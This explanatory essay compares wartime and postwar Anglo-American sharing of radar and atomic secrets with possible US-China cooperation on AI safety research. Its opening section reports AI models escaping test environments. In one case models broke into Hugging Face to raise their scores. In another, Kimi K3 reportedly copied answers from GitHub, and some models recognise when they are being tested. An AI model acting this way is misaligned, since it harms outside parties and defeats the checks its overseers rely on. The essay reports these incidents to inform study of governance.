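# What wartime and postwar Anglo-American technology sharing teaches about AI safety cooperation between rivals

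## What would it mean for AI rivals to share safety research?

AI safety research is technical work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The United States and China build the world's most powerful AI systems and compete intensely over them. It is still unclear whether they could exchange safety research without also giving away a strategic advantage. Britain and the United States faced a similar question between 1940 and 1958. They shared their most secret military science, first on radar and then on atomic energy, before stopping and later starting again.

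The first reason for rivals to share safety research is that an AI accident can cause damage outside the place where it started. In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models found an unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained material that raised their test scores. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but the same attack could have worked against a victim in another country, and a hospital or a power grid would have suffered more.

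Researchers worry most about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The July incident was less serious because OpenAI eventually stepped in. A true loss of control would presumably affect everyone, whichever country it began in.

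Each side gains if the other's systems are safer. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the United States has an interest in seeing AI-enabled cyber incidents contained before they spread through third countries and shared software, even if it does not trust China or share its best models. China has the same interest.

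Each side also has a reason to hold back, because research that makes a rival's systems safer may also make them stronger. If country A gives a safety result to country B, A's expected gain is the reduction in the chance of an accident in B that reaches A, multiplied by the harm such an accident would do. A's loss is whatever strategic advantage B draws from the result. If the gain is larger than the loss, A should share the result even if B gives nothing in return, provided that B will use it. Nobody can measure these quantities well, and much of the disagreement about cooperation comes from different guesses about their size.

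This makes sharing safety research easier than slowing down. Zhang and Du call the race itself a prisoner's dilemma because a laboratory that slows while its competitors continue may lose its edge. They see a similar tension in disclosure. A company that reports a failure helps everyone else avoid it, but only that company faces the negative consequences of reporting, and the report may show attackers where it is weak.

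### Models, weights, training and evaluation

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) repeats a common, stricter definition, which covers only highly capable general models whose capabilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. Examples of frontier models include Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, and Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

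Such a model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units arranged in layers, with each layer passing numbers to the next. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training by repeatedly showing the model an example, measuring its error and adjusting the weights slightly.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses with smaller datasets and feedback on its answers.

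A rival would most like to have the weights, because they are the product of all that spending. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it for another purpose. Some developers, such as Moonshot, publish their weights, while most leading American companies keep theirs secret. Even when the weights are secret, a developer can copy some of a stronger model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on the stronger one's answers.

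Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can break into computer networks or will help somebody make a weapon. Test results from before release do not reliably predict what happens in real use, and some models now recognise when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found so much of this awareness in one Anthropic model that it concluded its tests could not reliably show how well the model's behaviour matched its makers' intentions.

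### Two examples of safety research

"Capability" here means what an AI system can do, especially what would give a rival a strategic advantage. Some safety research has almost nothing to do with capability, but some is hard to separate from it.

A format for reporting incidents has about as little to do with capability as any safety research does. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, drew one up for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. They collected 88 possible questions about an incident from four existing schemes and cut them to 29, seven of them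 mandatory. The questions include the date, the severity of the harm, the people affected, the type of model and the task it was doing.

Deciding which incidents count is hard, and research can help. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for when an incident needs an international response and applies them to ten cases. Five cases warranted a response, two warranted only an alert, and three were screened out. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, but less well for harm that builds up from many small interactions. Under these criteria, the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model triggers a response at once. California's law on frontier AI treats a theft of weights as a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. Booth notes that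 OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face attack.

Two countries that shared such a format would at least be describing the same things. In August 2026, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported a claim by an American security firm, Frontier Security, that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government test environment. *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily), reported that the British institute disagreed and blamed a badly configured test. According to that article, the model had copied the answers from GitHub, a code-sharing site that the environment left reachable, and had attacked nobody. A standard form would have made both sides state what the model did, what access it had and whether anyone was harmed, though it would not have settled who was right. None of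 those answers would teach a rival to build a better model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a safety technique that also makes models more useful. A model that has only been pre-trained is good at continuing text, but it may answer a question with more questions, or with a rude reply like those in its internet training data. Developers therefore collect people's judgements of its answers and adjust its weights to make the answers people like more likely and the ones they dislike less likely. This can teach the model to refuse to help with a crime. It also teaches the model to follow instructions, which is as useful to a government or an army as it is to a customer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning from human feedback as its example of a capability externality, a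 gain in performance that comes as a side effect of safety research.

The technique is already public, so nobody could keep it from a rival. Deciding whether to share would be difficult if only one side knew a successor method that made models both more obedient and more useful.

### Who the rivals are, and what they might do together

A rival here is a state or company in strategic competition with another. The most important pair of rival states is the United States and China. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that observers see China as slightly behind at the cutting edge. Relations over AI are poor, even though the two governments opened a formal dialogue on it in September 2026. That same month, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including Moonshot, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. China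 called the accusation groundless.

Companies are rivals too, both within each country and across the border. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China and say that the United States must protect its lead for national security. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, notes that both companies also call for cooperation with China on safety. These positions are consistent if safety and capability can be separated.

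"The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities" (Bengio et al.) argues that rivals can share much of what safety researchers learn, at least outside sensitive intellectual property, to everyone's benefit and "at little to no competitive cost". The paper came out of a meeting in Singapore and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. It offers Boeing and Airbus as a model, since they compete for aircraft orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. The comparison fits companies better than states, because Washington and Beijing fear that a better AI model could decide who holds military power.

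Cooperation can also involve more or less contact. Bucknall and colleagues use the term to cover both "coordination" and "collaboration". In coordination, parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, then pursue them separately. Their example is a statement from a 2024 meeting in Seoul, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent on AI but set up no joint project. In collaboration, parties do the work jointly, as when the American and British AI safety institutes tested models together. Handing a finished result to another country, which then uses it at home, fits neither definition neatly. It reveals more than a joint statement but less than having researchers from both countries work in one laboratory.

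### Why look at Britain and the United States?

Anglo-American technology sharing between 1940 and 1958 is a useful case partly because so much was at stake. Radar helped decide the air and sea war, and the atomic bomb changed warfare. Yet the partners were also competitors. Both expected atomic energy to matter for industry after the war, and some American officials suspected that Britain wanted American secrets for commercial reasons.

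The record is also unusually good. The two governments wrote down much of what they would share, with whom and for what purpose, so historians can compare the promises with what followed. The exchange failed more than once and recovered, which lets historians compare good and bad periods between the same two countries, although the end of the war and the Soviet atomic bomb also changed the circumstances.

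The main weakness of the case is that Britain and the United States were allies. Even in 1940, when the United States was still neutral, its government wanted Britain to survive. From December 1941 they fought the same enemies, and from 1949 the North Atlantic Treaty bound them to defend each other. Allies can compete, sometimes bitterly, but one ally usually benefits when the other grows stronger, while a rival's added strength is a danger. Because they were allies, Britain and the United States shared weapons science so that each would have the weapons, or at least help build them. The proposal for AI is to share safety research but not capabilities.

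Trust matters more as the safety technology being shared gets more complex. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites Jeffrey Ding's work on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Allies start with some of that trust, but rivals would have to find a substitute or share only simpler technologies.

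Rivals may therefore learn more from the Anglo-American failures than from the successes. If a vague promise broke down between two friendly governments during a war, a similar one is unlikely to hold between Washington and Beijing. Rivals can use an arrangement that worked for the allies as a guide only if it would have worked without the common enemy.

### Timeline, 1940 to 1958

- September 1940: A British mission under the scientist Henry Tizard shows American officials the cavity magnetron, a device for compact, powerful radar.
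- October 1941: President Franklin Roosevelt suggests to Prime Minister Winston Churchill that the two countries coordinate their atomic research or conduct it jointly.
- June 1942: Roosevelt and Churchill discuss an atomic partnership at Hyde Park, New York, without a written agreement.
- December 1942: Roosevelt approves a policy that restricts atomic exchange with Britain.
- August 1943: Roosevelt and Churchill sign the Quebec Agreement, which restores exchange and creates the Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian officials.
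- September 1944: Roosevelt and Churchill agree in a private note at Hyde Park to continue atomic collaboration after the war.
- November 1945: The American, British and Canadian leaders sign a memorandum in Washington in favour of full atomic cooperation.
- August 1946: President Harry Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, which puts atomic information under strict legal secrecy.
- January 1948: The three governments adopt the *modus vivendi*, an informal arrangement for limited exchange.
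- August 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- February 1950: British police arrest Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.
- October 1952: Britain tests its first atomic bomb.
- August 1954: President Dwight Eisenhower signs a new Atomic Energy Act, which permits some exchange with allies on the military use of atomic weapons.
- October 1957: The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.
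- October 1957: Eisenhower and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan issue a Declaration of Common Purpose in Washington.
- November 1957: Britain carries out its first successful hydrogen bomb test.
- July 1958: Eisenhower signs amendments to the Atomic Energy Act that allow closer exchange on weapons.
- July 1958: Britain and the United States sign the Mutual Defence Agreement.

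## How did Britain and the United States begin exchanging military secrets in 1940?

In September 1940 a small group of British scientists and officers showed the American government most of Britain's secret military science. The United States was still neutral, and the visitors didn't ask it to promise anything in return. Henry Tizard, the rector of Imperial College in London, led the group. He had chaired the committee that started British radar. The visit, known as the Tizard Mission, began an exchange of radar research that lasted until the end of the war.

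### Britain's position in the summer of 1940

France surrendered to Germany in June 1940. The British Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Staff Conversations with the United States of America* (1940), a draft paper from that month, assumed that Germany could now use all the territory and resources of mainland France. Britain had advanced weapon designs but too few factories to build them. Edward Bowen, a radar scientist on Henry Tizard's mission to the United States, recalled in a memoir quoted in the web history *The Tizard Mission* that Tizard expected Britain to reach the limit of its productive capacity soon, above all in electronics. Tizard wanted American factories to make British devices and American scientists to develop them further.

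The American government was friendly to Britain but wary of sharing secrets. In his foreword to Florence's *Courting a Reluctant Ally* (2004), Rear Admiral Thomas Brooks writes that after the fall of France, American officials feared Britain would be defeated quickly, exposing any American secrets it held. The two navies had also been competitors between the wars. In June 1940 the US Navy turned down a British proposal to cooperate on intercepting and decoding foreign messages.

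### Bargain first or disclose first?

The idea of a full exchange predated the crisis. After war broke out in 1939, Archibald Hill, a scientist and Member of Parliament, went to Washington as an adviser at the British embassy. According to *International Science & Military Security*, a chapter of the British official war history, he found American scientists eager to help, but the secrecy rules of the War and Navy Departments allowed only minor help unless the two governments agreed on a formal plan. Hill concluded that Britain should offer a complete "interchange", the wartime word for a two-way exchange of secret scientific information. He was assured "on very high authority" that President Roosevelt would accept. The ambassador, Lord Lothian, cabled the Foreign Office for permission to ask the President. Hill waited seven weeks for an answer, then gave up and worked on cooperation with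 Canada.

Government departments in London were already less cautious than official policy. The War Office had told American officers about all its equipment in production, and the Admiralty had set up a committee to manage its disclosures. The government still had to decide whether to offer everything, including devices that had not reached production, and whether to demand something in return.

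The case for bargaining was that Britain could not take a secret back once it had shared it, and the United States might accept everything and stay neutral. Sharing a secret with more people also made a leak more likely. The British hesitated to share their best radar device for fear that German intelligence would get it, according to *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985). Bournemouth University's *The Tizzard Mission* reports that neither Winston Churchill, prime minister from May 1940, nor the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt agreed with Tizard at first. *Top Secret Exchange* (Zimmerman, 1996) finds Churchill's part in the affair prominent but remarkably inconsistent. On 8 July Lothian wrote to Roosevelt to propose a small secret mission. In the letter, quoted in *World War II British scientific establishment*, he offered full details of British devices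 and said he hoped the Americans would reciprocate. Churchill did not give his final approval until 9 August.

Trading secret for secret was difficult because neither side knew what the other had. The British departments gave Tizard lists of what they hoped to learn, but most of the requests were vague. The Admiralty asked for "reciprocal information" about radar and submarine detection. The air authorities asked about new guns, de-icing equipment and engines, and named only one device, the Norden bombsight, which helped bombers aim from high altitude. The departments were mostly guessing that the Americans had worked on the same things as they had. The Americans could not have made an offer for a British invention they had never heard of, and a description good enough to let them judge its value would have revealed much of the secret.

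Britain also wanted American firms to make its equipment, which they could not do without knowing how it worked. Much of the disclosure was therefore necessary for Britain to get what it most needed.

Tizard's instructions for dealing with the Americans were, in his own words, "to tell them what they want to know". He was also to collect American information, but under his terms of reference this was not to be a bargaining point.

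### What the cavity magnetron did

Radar sends out a short pulse of radio waves and times the echo to measure the distance to an aircraft or ship. It also needs a narrow beam to find the target's direction. The width of the beam in degrees is roughly 60 times the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, so a small antenna needs short waves to make a narrow beam. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, a dish 75 centimetres across makes a beam about 8 degrees wide. At 1.5 metres, the wavelength of British airborne radar in 1939, the same beam would need an antenna more than 11 metres across, which no fighter could carry. The broad beams of the early airborne sets also hit the ground, and beyond a certain range the ground echo drowned out the echo from an aircraft.

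Engineers knew all this but had no strong source of short waves. In an ordinary vacuum tube, electrons take a little time to cross from one electrode to another. At very high frequencies, the voltage reverses before they arrive, so the tube's power output drops.

The cavity magnetron avoids this problem. It is a copper block with a round chamber in the middle and a ring of smaller cavities opening into it. A heated rod at the centre releases electrons, a high voltage pulls them outwards, and a magnetic field bends their paths so they circle the rod. As the electrons pass the openings, they make each cavity resonate, much as air blown across the mouth of a bottle makes a note. The size of the cavities determines the wavelength, and a small loop of wire in one of them carries the power out.

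John Randall and Henry Boot first ran a cavity magnetron at the University of Birmingham on 21 February 1940. It produced 400 watts at 9.8 centimetres, about ten times as much as the rival tubes their group was developing. Eric Megaw, at the General Electric Company's laboratory in Wembley, turned the wax-sealed experimental device into a compact tube for radar. In May 1940, days before the German attack on France, Maurice Ponte brought him magnetrons from Paris with large oxide-coated cathodes, which release the electrons and could supply far more current. Megaw adopted the idea, so Britain's most valuable secret was already partly the product of sharing between allies.

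The tube that went to America produced about 10 kilowatts at 10 centimetres, in pulses of around a millionth of a second. Brittain compares it with the tubes intended for a radar the Americans were developing, which had about a fifth of the power and a quarter of the frequency. That works out at roughly 2 kilowatts and 40 centimetres. The US Army had tested a magnetron at 9 centimetres in 1934, but it produced only about 2.5 watts and detected a ship half a mile away. By 1936 the Army's researchers had gone back to longer waves.

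The basic idea of the cavity magnetron was less secret than the British supposed. Redhead (2001), in *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada*, notes that Arthur Samuel of Bell Telephone Laboratories had applied for a patent on a four-cavity magnetron in 1934, and that two Soviet engineers published a 300-watt design in 1940. Japanese engineers had also built a cavity magnetron. But Britain's version was powerful, easy to cool and nearly ready for manufacture.

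### The meetings in Washington and New York

Tizard flew ahead in mid-August. Most of the others followed by ship with a black metal box of manuals, blueprints, circuit diagrams and films, along with magnetron number 12. The ship also carried more than a thousand British sailors who were to crew fifty old destroyers that the United States had just traded to Britain for bases.

Official meetings began on 10 September. The British described their coastal radar chain, expecting it to be new to the Americans, and learned that the US Navy had independently developed a similar long-wave radar for ships. Both sides were a little careful at first, and for some days the British only hinted that they had a powerful source of short waves.

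The important meeting took place on 19 September in the Washington apartment of Alfred Loomis, a banker turned physicist. He chaired the Microwave Committee of the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body that the US government had set up in June to develop weapons. The Americans went through their own work at 10 centimetres and admitted that they lacked a strong enough transmitter. Although the British offer had been open from the start, Bowen and his colleague John Cockcroft showed them the magnetron only after this.

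The British handed over the magnetron's drawings and construction details at Loomis's country house on 28 and 29 September. The Americans agreed that if it worked as described, Bell would make copies at once. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that Loomis thought it put the Americans two years ahead, and that they were getting "infinitely more from the British than we could give them".

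The Americans withheld the Norden bombsight. Roosevelt apologised, but said Britain could have it only if someone showed that Germany already had something similar. War History Online's *Top-Secret British Military Inventions Given to USA for Further Development* attributes the refusal to fear that Germany would capture one, and adds that the mission received only the barest information. Tizard asked for the sight's outside dimensions so that Britain could prepare its bombers in case the Americans changed their minds. The refusal probably did Britain little harm. In June a senior British air officer had written that Britain's new sight was just as good, though he still wanted American ones because production at home would take time. Even so, the refusal was an exception to Tizard's report that the Americans had matched British generosity.

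British disclosure also had gaps. The jet engine was on Tizard's list, yet General Henry Arnold, the head of the US Army's air forces, was completely shocked to learn in spring 1941 that Britain had built one and was about to fly it. Tizard does not seem to have known the technical details himself, and permission to tell everything was of limited use on subjects that nobody in the delegation understood well.

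### Six cavities or eight?

On 6 October Bowen took the magnetron to a Bell laboratory in New Jersey and switched it on, and it worked immediately. The next day the director of Bell Laboratories called him, sounding agitated, and asked him to come back. Bell's engineers had X-rayed the magnetron and found eight cavities, but the drawings showed six.

Bowen had no explanation, and the Americans suspected a trick. In Redhead's account, which follows Bowen's memoir, they telephoned Megaw in England. He was puzzled too, until he remembered making the first ten tubes with six cavities, the eleventh with seven and the twelfth with eight. In the rush, nobody had changed the drawings. Bell copied the sample rather than the drawings.

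Ciardiello, in *The development of the British cavity magnetron*, accepts the mismatch and the telephone call but explains the mismatch differently. Megaw's report from October 1940 lists four tubes with eight cavities, so number 12 was not the only one. Megaw had redesigned the magnetron to work in the weaker field of a light permanent magnet. His laboratory director's diary records that visitors saw the eight-cavity version on 6 August, the day before Bowen chose number 12 to take to America. Ciardiello thinks it most likely that somebody had already prepared the papers with drawings of the six-cavity version, the approved version until that day. This explanation is more convincing than Bowen's, which he published more than forty years later, because it rests on documents from 1940.

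On either account, an innocent mistake looked like deception for a day or so, even between friendly governments. The Americans found the mistake because they had the device as well as the paperwork, and they cleared it up by telephoning the man who had designed it. Rivals who exchanged only documents might never find such an error, or might find it and assume it was deliberate.

### The Radiation Laboratory and the liaison offices

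Bell received an order for thirty copies and had delivered five by 2 December. They went to a new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which the mission had urged the Americans to create. The National Defense Research Committee had no power to run laboratories, so it gave MIT a contract. MIT was near the sea and an airfield, and already had physicists who knew about short waves. According to MIT News' *How the Tizard Mission paved the way for research at MIT*, Loomis provided the first money, and the founders named it the "Radiation Laboratory" to hide its work on radar.

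The laboratory opened in November 1940. Bowen stayed on as British liaison officer and outlined the specification for its first airborne radar. The laboratory employed 450 people at the end of 1941 and 4,000 in 1944, and it designed about 150 different radar sets. American industry mattered as much as the laboratory. Two British companies produced about 2,000 magnetrons by the end of 1941, while the American company Raytheon later reached 2,400 a day.

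The two countries also shared "identification, friend or foe" equipment, which helped prevent accidents by letting radar operators tell friendly aircraft and ships from hostile ones. The Americans had their own system, but neither country could recognise the other's aircraft without a common standard, so in July 1942 the responsible American committee recommended the British system for both countries' forces. Both sides worried that an enemy could send the question signal and use the replies as an easy early warning of approaching aircraft.

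Each government opened an office in the other's capital to keep information moving after the mission went home. The British Central Scientific Office began work in Washington in January 1941 under the physicist Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist. The American office in London followed that spring. Each office came to focus on collecting what its own country wanted. Although the governments had given up bargaining, their representatives still found a little of it useful. *International Science & Military Security* reports that each office soon learned to hand out some of its own country's information "as a sort of bait".

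The Washington office struggled at first. London recalled Darwin after his first term and left his secretary to run the office with one chemist. Some officials saw the office as little more than a post office, and the secretary resigned in 1942. After an inquiry, the government moved the office to another ministry and gave it a supervising committee that included the research heads of the main supply departments. It never had more than eleven staff. American firms were usually willing to help, but despite long efforts the office completely failed to learn the manufacturing processes it wanted in heavy chemicals.

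Ministers in London wavered too. Late in 1940 they worried that neutral America had weaker security than Britain, and suggested dividing the parts of especially secret equipment among several firms so that none would know the whole. In December a committee of ministers decided that disclosure of any device Britain was not having made in America should depend on how the Americans were behaving over supplies. This return to bargaining lasted only a few weeks. In January 1941 Roosevelt's government put the Lend-Lease Bill before Congress to supply Britain without immediate payment, which made the committee's rule look ungenerous. The ministers replaced it with what was in effect a negative list, which allowed Britain to share everything except operations about to take place and ideas still too immature to pass on.

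### Did generosity pay?

Brooks writes that Britain offered almost unlimited access to its secrets without asking for anything in return, and concludes, "Their strategy worked." Tizard reported that British openness had deeply impressed the American officers and scientists he met. The American military departments had given Hill very little before Britain made its offer.

But Britain had little to lose. It could still use the magnetron after sharing it, it could not build enough of them alone, and the principle had already appeared in a Soviet journal. A stronger United States was also good for Britain. The serious danger was a leak to Germany, but the Germans got their cavity magnetron from a British bomber that crashed near Rotterdam in February 1943.

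Roosevelt also favored helping Britain. In the interview *Churchill and American Aid*, the historian David Reynolds says that the President wanted to keep Britain in the war but could not be sure it would survive the summer. The United States had offered the destroyers before anyone in Washington had seen the magnetron. But WETA's *The Tizard Mission* points out that strong isolationist feeling limited how openly Roosevelt could help, and his armed services were more protective of their secrets than he was. Britain's openness probably had the most influence on the armed services.

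Nobody knows what harder bargaining would have achieved, because Britain never really tried it. Hill's failure is weak evidence, since France had not yet fallen. The cases where openness failed are more useful evidence. Openness worked in radar, where each side gained when the other learned more, but it did not win Britain the Norden bombsight or the chemical processes, whose American owners valued them partly because others did not have them.

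Rivals are seldom in that position, so the Tizard Mission supports disclosing first only when the other side could do little harm with what it learns, as with a format for reporting AI incidents. Even then, a rival might share nothing in return.

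## Why did atomic exchange break down in 1942, and how was it restored in 1943?

Atomic exchange between Britain and the United States collapsed at the end of 1942, while the radar exchange continued. Britain had led atomic research in 1941 and responded coolly when President Roosevelt offered a joint project. A year later the United States was well ahead and cut Britain off from most of its work. Roosevelt and Churchill restored the exchange in August 1943 with a written agreement, though Britain never got all the access it wanted.

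### Two ways to make a bomb

An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing energy and more neutrons that split other atoms. Uranium-235 can sustain a reaction fast enough to explode, but it makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same and barely heavier, so separating the two is very hard. In gaseous diffusion, engineers pump a uranium gas against a barrier full of tiny holes. The lighter molecules get through slightly faster, and they repeat the step thousands of times. In electromagnetic separation, a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones bend more sharply.

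The alternative is plutonium. A nuclear reactor, then called a pile, turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can extract. Early reactors used graphite or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to slow neutrons. A reactor also produces heat that can generate electricity, so a country that learned to make plutonium would learn something about nuclear power, a possible new industry.

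### Britain turns down a joint project

In spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235. Other physicists had assumed it would take tons. The British government set up a scientific committee, code-named MAUD, to investigate. The committee's July 1941 report described how to build a uranium bomb and predicted that one might be ready by the end of 1943. Churchill and the chiefs of staff had accepted the committee's advice by September. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, calls this the first decision by any state to acquire an atomic bomb.

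The committee also wanted to keep working with the Americans. In 1940 the Tizard Mission had told them about British atomic research, but they had sent little back. Lyman Briggs, the official in charge of American uranium research, had locked the British papers in a safe. In August 1941 the Birmingham physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded. An American who met him recalled that he told Briggs's committee to work only on the bomb. He said it would cost $25 million and that Britain had neither the money nor the people to build it.

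Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research as head of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October. Two days later Roosevelt wrote to Churchill, suggesting they discuss the subject so that their countries' work could be "coordinated or even jointly conducted". Churchill did not reply until December, when he said he was willing to collaborate but proposed no joint project, and the two programmes stayed separate.

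British officials doubted that the Americans could keep the secret, although a Soviet agent in London, John Cairncross, gave Moscow the MAUD report. They also feared that the United States would withdraw from world affairs after the war and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned him that whoever owned a uranium separation plant could dictate terms to everyone else. Cherwell wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he did not want to put himself "completely at his mercy".

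Cherwell was right about the danger, but his advice depended on Britain being able to build the plant itself. Brown thinks the British overestimated their scientific lead and that imperial habits kept them from seeing what they could afford. Their lead was mostly in theory and small experiments, which would lose their value once the Americans had done the same work.

### The United States overtakes Britain

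Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 brought the United States into the war and made far more money available for the atomic project. In March 1942 Roosevelt told Bush to push the project and wrote that time was "very much of the essence" (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, 1942). The Army began taking over that summer, and in September it put Brigadier General Leslie Groves in charge of what became the Manhattan Project. By December its leaders expected to spend about $400 million, sixteen times Oliphant's figure.

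Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot separation plant. On 30 July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, told Churchill that its pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". He wanted to merge the project with the American one while Britain still had something to contribute.

Churchill and Roosevelt discussed the bomb in June 1942 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and Churchill left believing Roosevelt had promised that they would share everything as equals. The State Department's historians have found no official record of their talks there (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). The International Churchill Society (2013) points out that, because nobody wrote the agreement down, the Americans running the project could be unaware of it or pretend to be.

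The Americans began narrowing the exchange before they announced a new rule. On 12 November the Military Policy Committee, a small group under Bush that oversaw the project, allowed free exchange only on the reactor work in Chicago. The committee named one scientist on each side to handle that work, according to its minutes (National Security Archive, 1942). Everything else had to go through James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's closest colleague, and his British and Canadian counterparts.

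### "Used now by the recipient"

In a letter to Bush on 14 December 1942, Conant argued for restricting atomic exchange with Britain. Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, quotes his argument that the only reason for allies to share military secrets was presumably to help win the current war. Britain was not going to produce uranium-235 or plutonium during the war, so telling it how would not help.

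The next day the committee made the same argument, partly in the same words, in the National Security Archive's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). It considered ending the exchange altogether, or sharing everything, including production methods and staff. It recommended a compromise under which each country would receive only information that could be "used now by the recipient". The committee applied this rule to each part of the project:

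| Work | What Britain would receive | Committee's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | Nothing | Britain was doing no work on it |
| Gaseous diffusion | Unrestricted exchange with the American firms building the plant | Britain was developing its own process |
| Plutonium and heavy water | Scientific research, but no plant designs | Britain and Canada planned no full-scale plants |
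| Bomb design | Nothing | No separate reason given |

Roosevelt approved the policy before the end of December, and the British learned of it in January 1943.

The rule favoured the United States, though it looked even-handed. Britain had no plans for a full-scale plant partly because, as the committee noted, it was relying on the Americans to build one. The Americans then used that reliance as a reason to exclude Britain. Any rule that gives each side only what it can already use will favour the side that is ahead. An AI agreement that shared safety methods only with countries able to train the largest models would have the same effect.

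Conant also saw that a partial exchange would be hard to run. He wrote that the line between research and development was "nebulous", and that the same people often worked on both. If scientists were to talk freely about one and not the other, somebody had to define the difference.

### Why did the Americans want to restrict Britain?

The committee gave security as its reason. It wrote that secrets would be easier to control if they stayed in the United States, and that the work had only just begun to produce military secrets of the highest importance. Some Americans also distrusted the British and Canadian teams because they included many foreign-born scientists.

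The Americans were also concerned about industry after the war. Wellerstein writes that Conant and Bush suspected Britain of wanting the information for its postwar scientific and commercial position, although Conant left this out of his letter. Wallace Akers, the director of the British project, came from Imperial Chemical Industries, a large company that could have profited from atomic power. The committee's report predicted that atomic power could change economic relations throughout the world, and insisted that the United States must be among the countries that built the plants.

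Groves wanted to tell the British as little as possible. His biographer, Robert Norris, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's article that "Anglophobia was in his DNA". This dislike of Britain probably made Groves stricter, but officials could support the policy without feeling the same way. Stimson, the secretary of war, thought the United States was doing ninety per cent of the work and should share no more than it had to.

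Britain's agreement with the Soviet Union to exchange weapons information gave the Americans another reason for caution. The two countries were allies against Germany and had signed it in September 1942, so an atomic secret given to London might now reach Moscow officially. Coldspur's *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement* describes American officials as very wary of the agreement, and adds that Roosevelt apparently did not know about it when Britain signed it. The committee did not mention it in December, so it probably reinforced a policy that Bush and Conant already wanted. The concern was still reasonable, because a country sharing secrets has to consider the recipient's agreements with other countries.

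### How much could Britain do about it?

Britain stopped sending scientists to the United States in retaliation. The Americans then stopped sharing information altogether, and the British-Canadian reactor laboratory in Montreal suffered badly.

The British considered building a bomb alone. A diffusion plant producing a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would cost up to £3 million to develop and £50 million to build. A reactor producing the same amount of plutonium would have to be in Canada, where it would cost £5 million and take up to five years, and its heavy water plants would cost another £5 million to £10 million. The project would need 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and it would probably finish too late to affect the war in Europe. The British officials and scientists who studied the plan all agreed that Britain should first approach the Americans again.

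Canada probably could not have put much pressure on Washington with its uranium or the heavy water plant under construction at Trail, British Columbia. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, argued that the Americans had already bought the entire output of both. Villa, in *Alliance Politics and Atomic Collaboration, 1941-1943*, thinks Canada's position was weak anyway, because the Americans could get enough uranium elsewhere. By December 1943, he reports, the Belgian Congo had produced 6,500 tons of high-grade ore and Colorado 2,000 tons of poorer ore, compared with 690 tons from Canada. Even if the Americans used uranium as wastefully as possible, they would need 4,404 tons by February 1945, and Congolese and American ore alone would give them 4,518.

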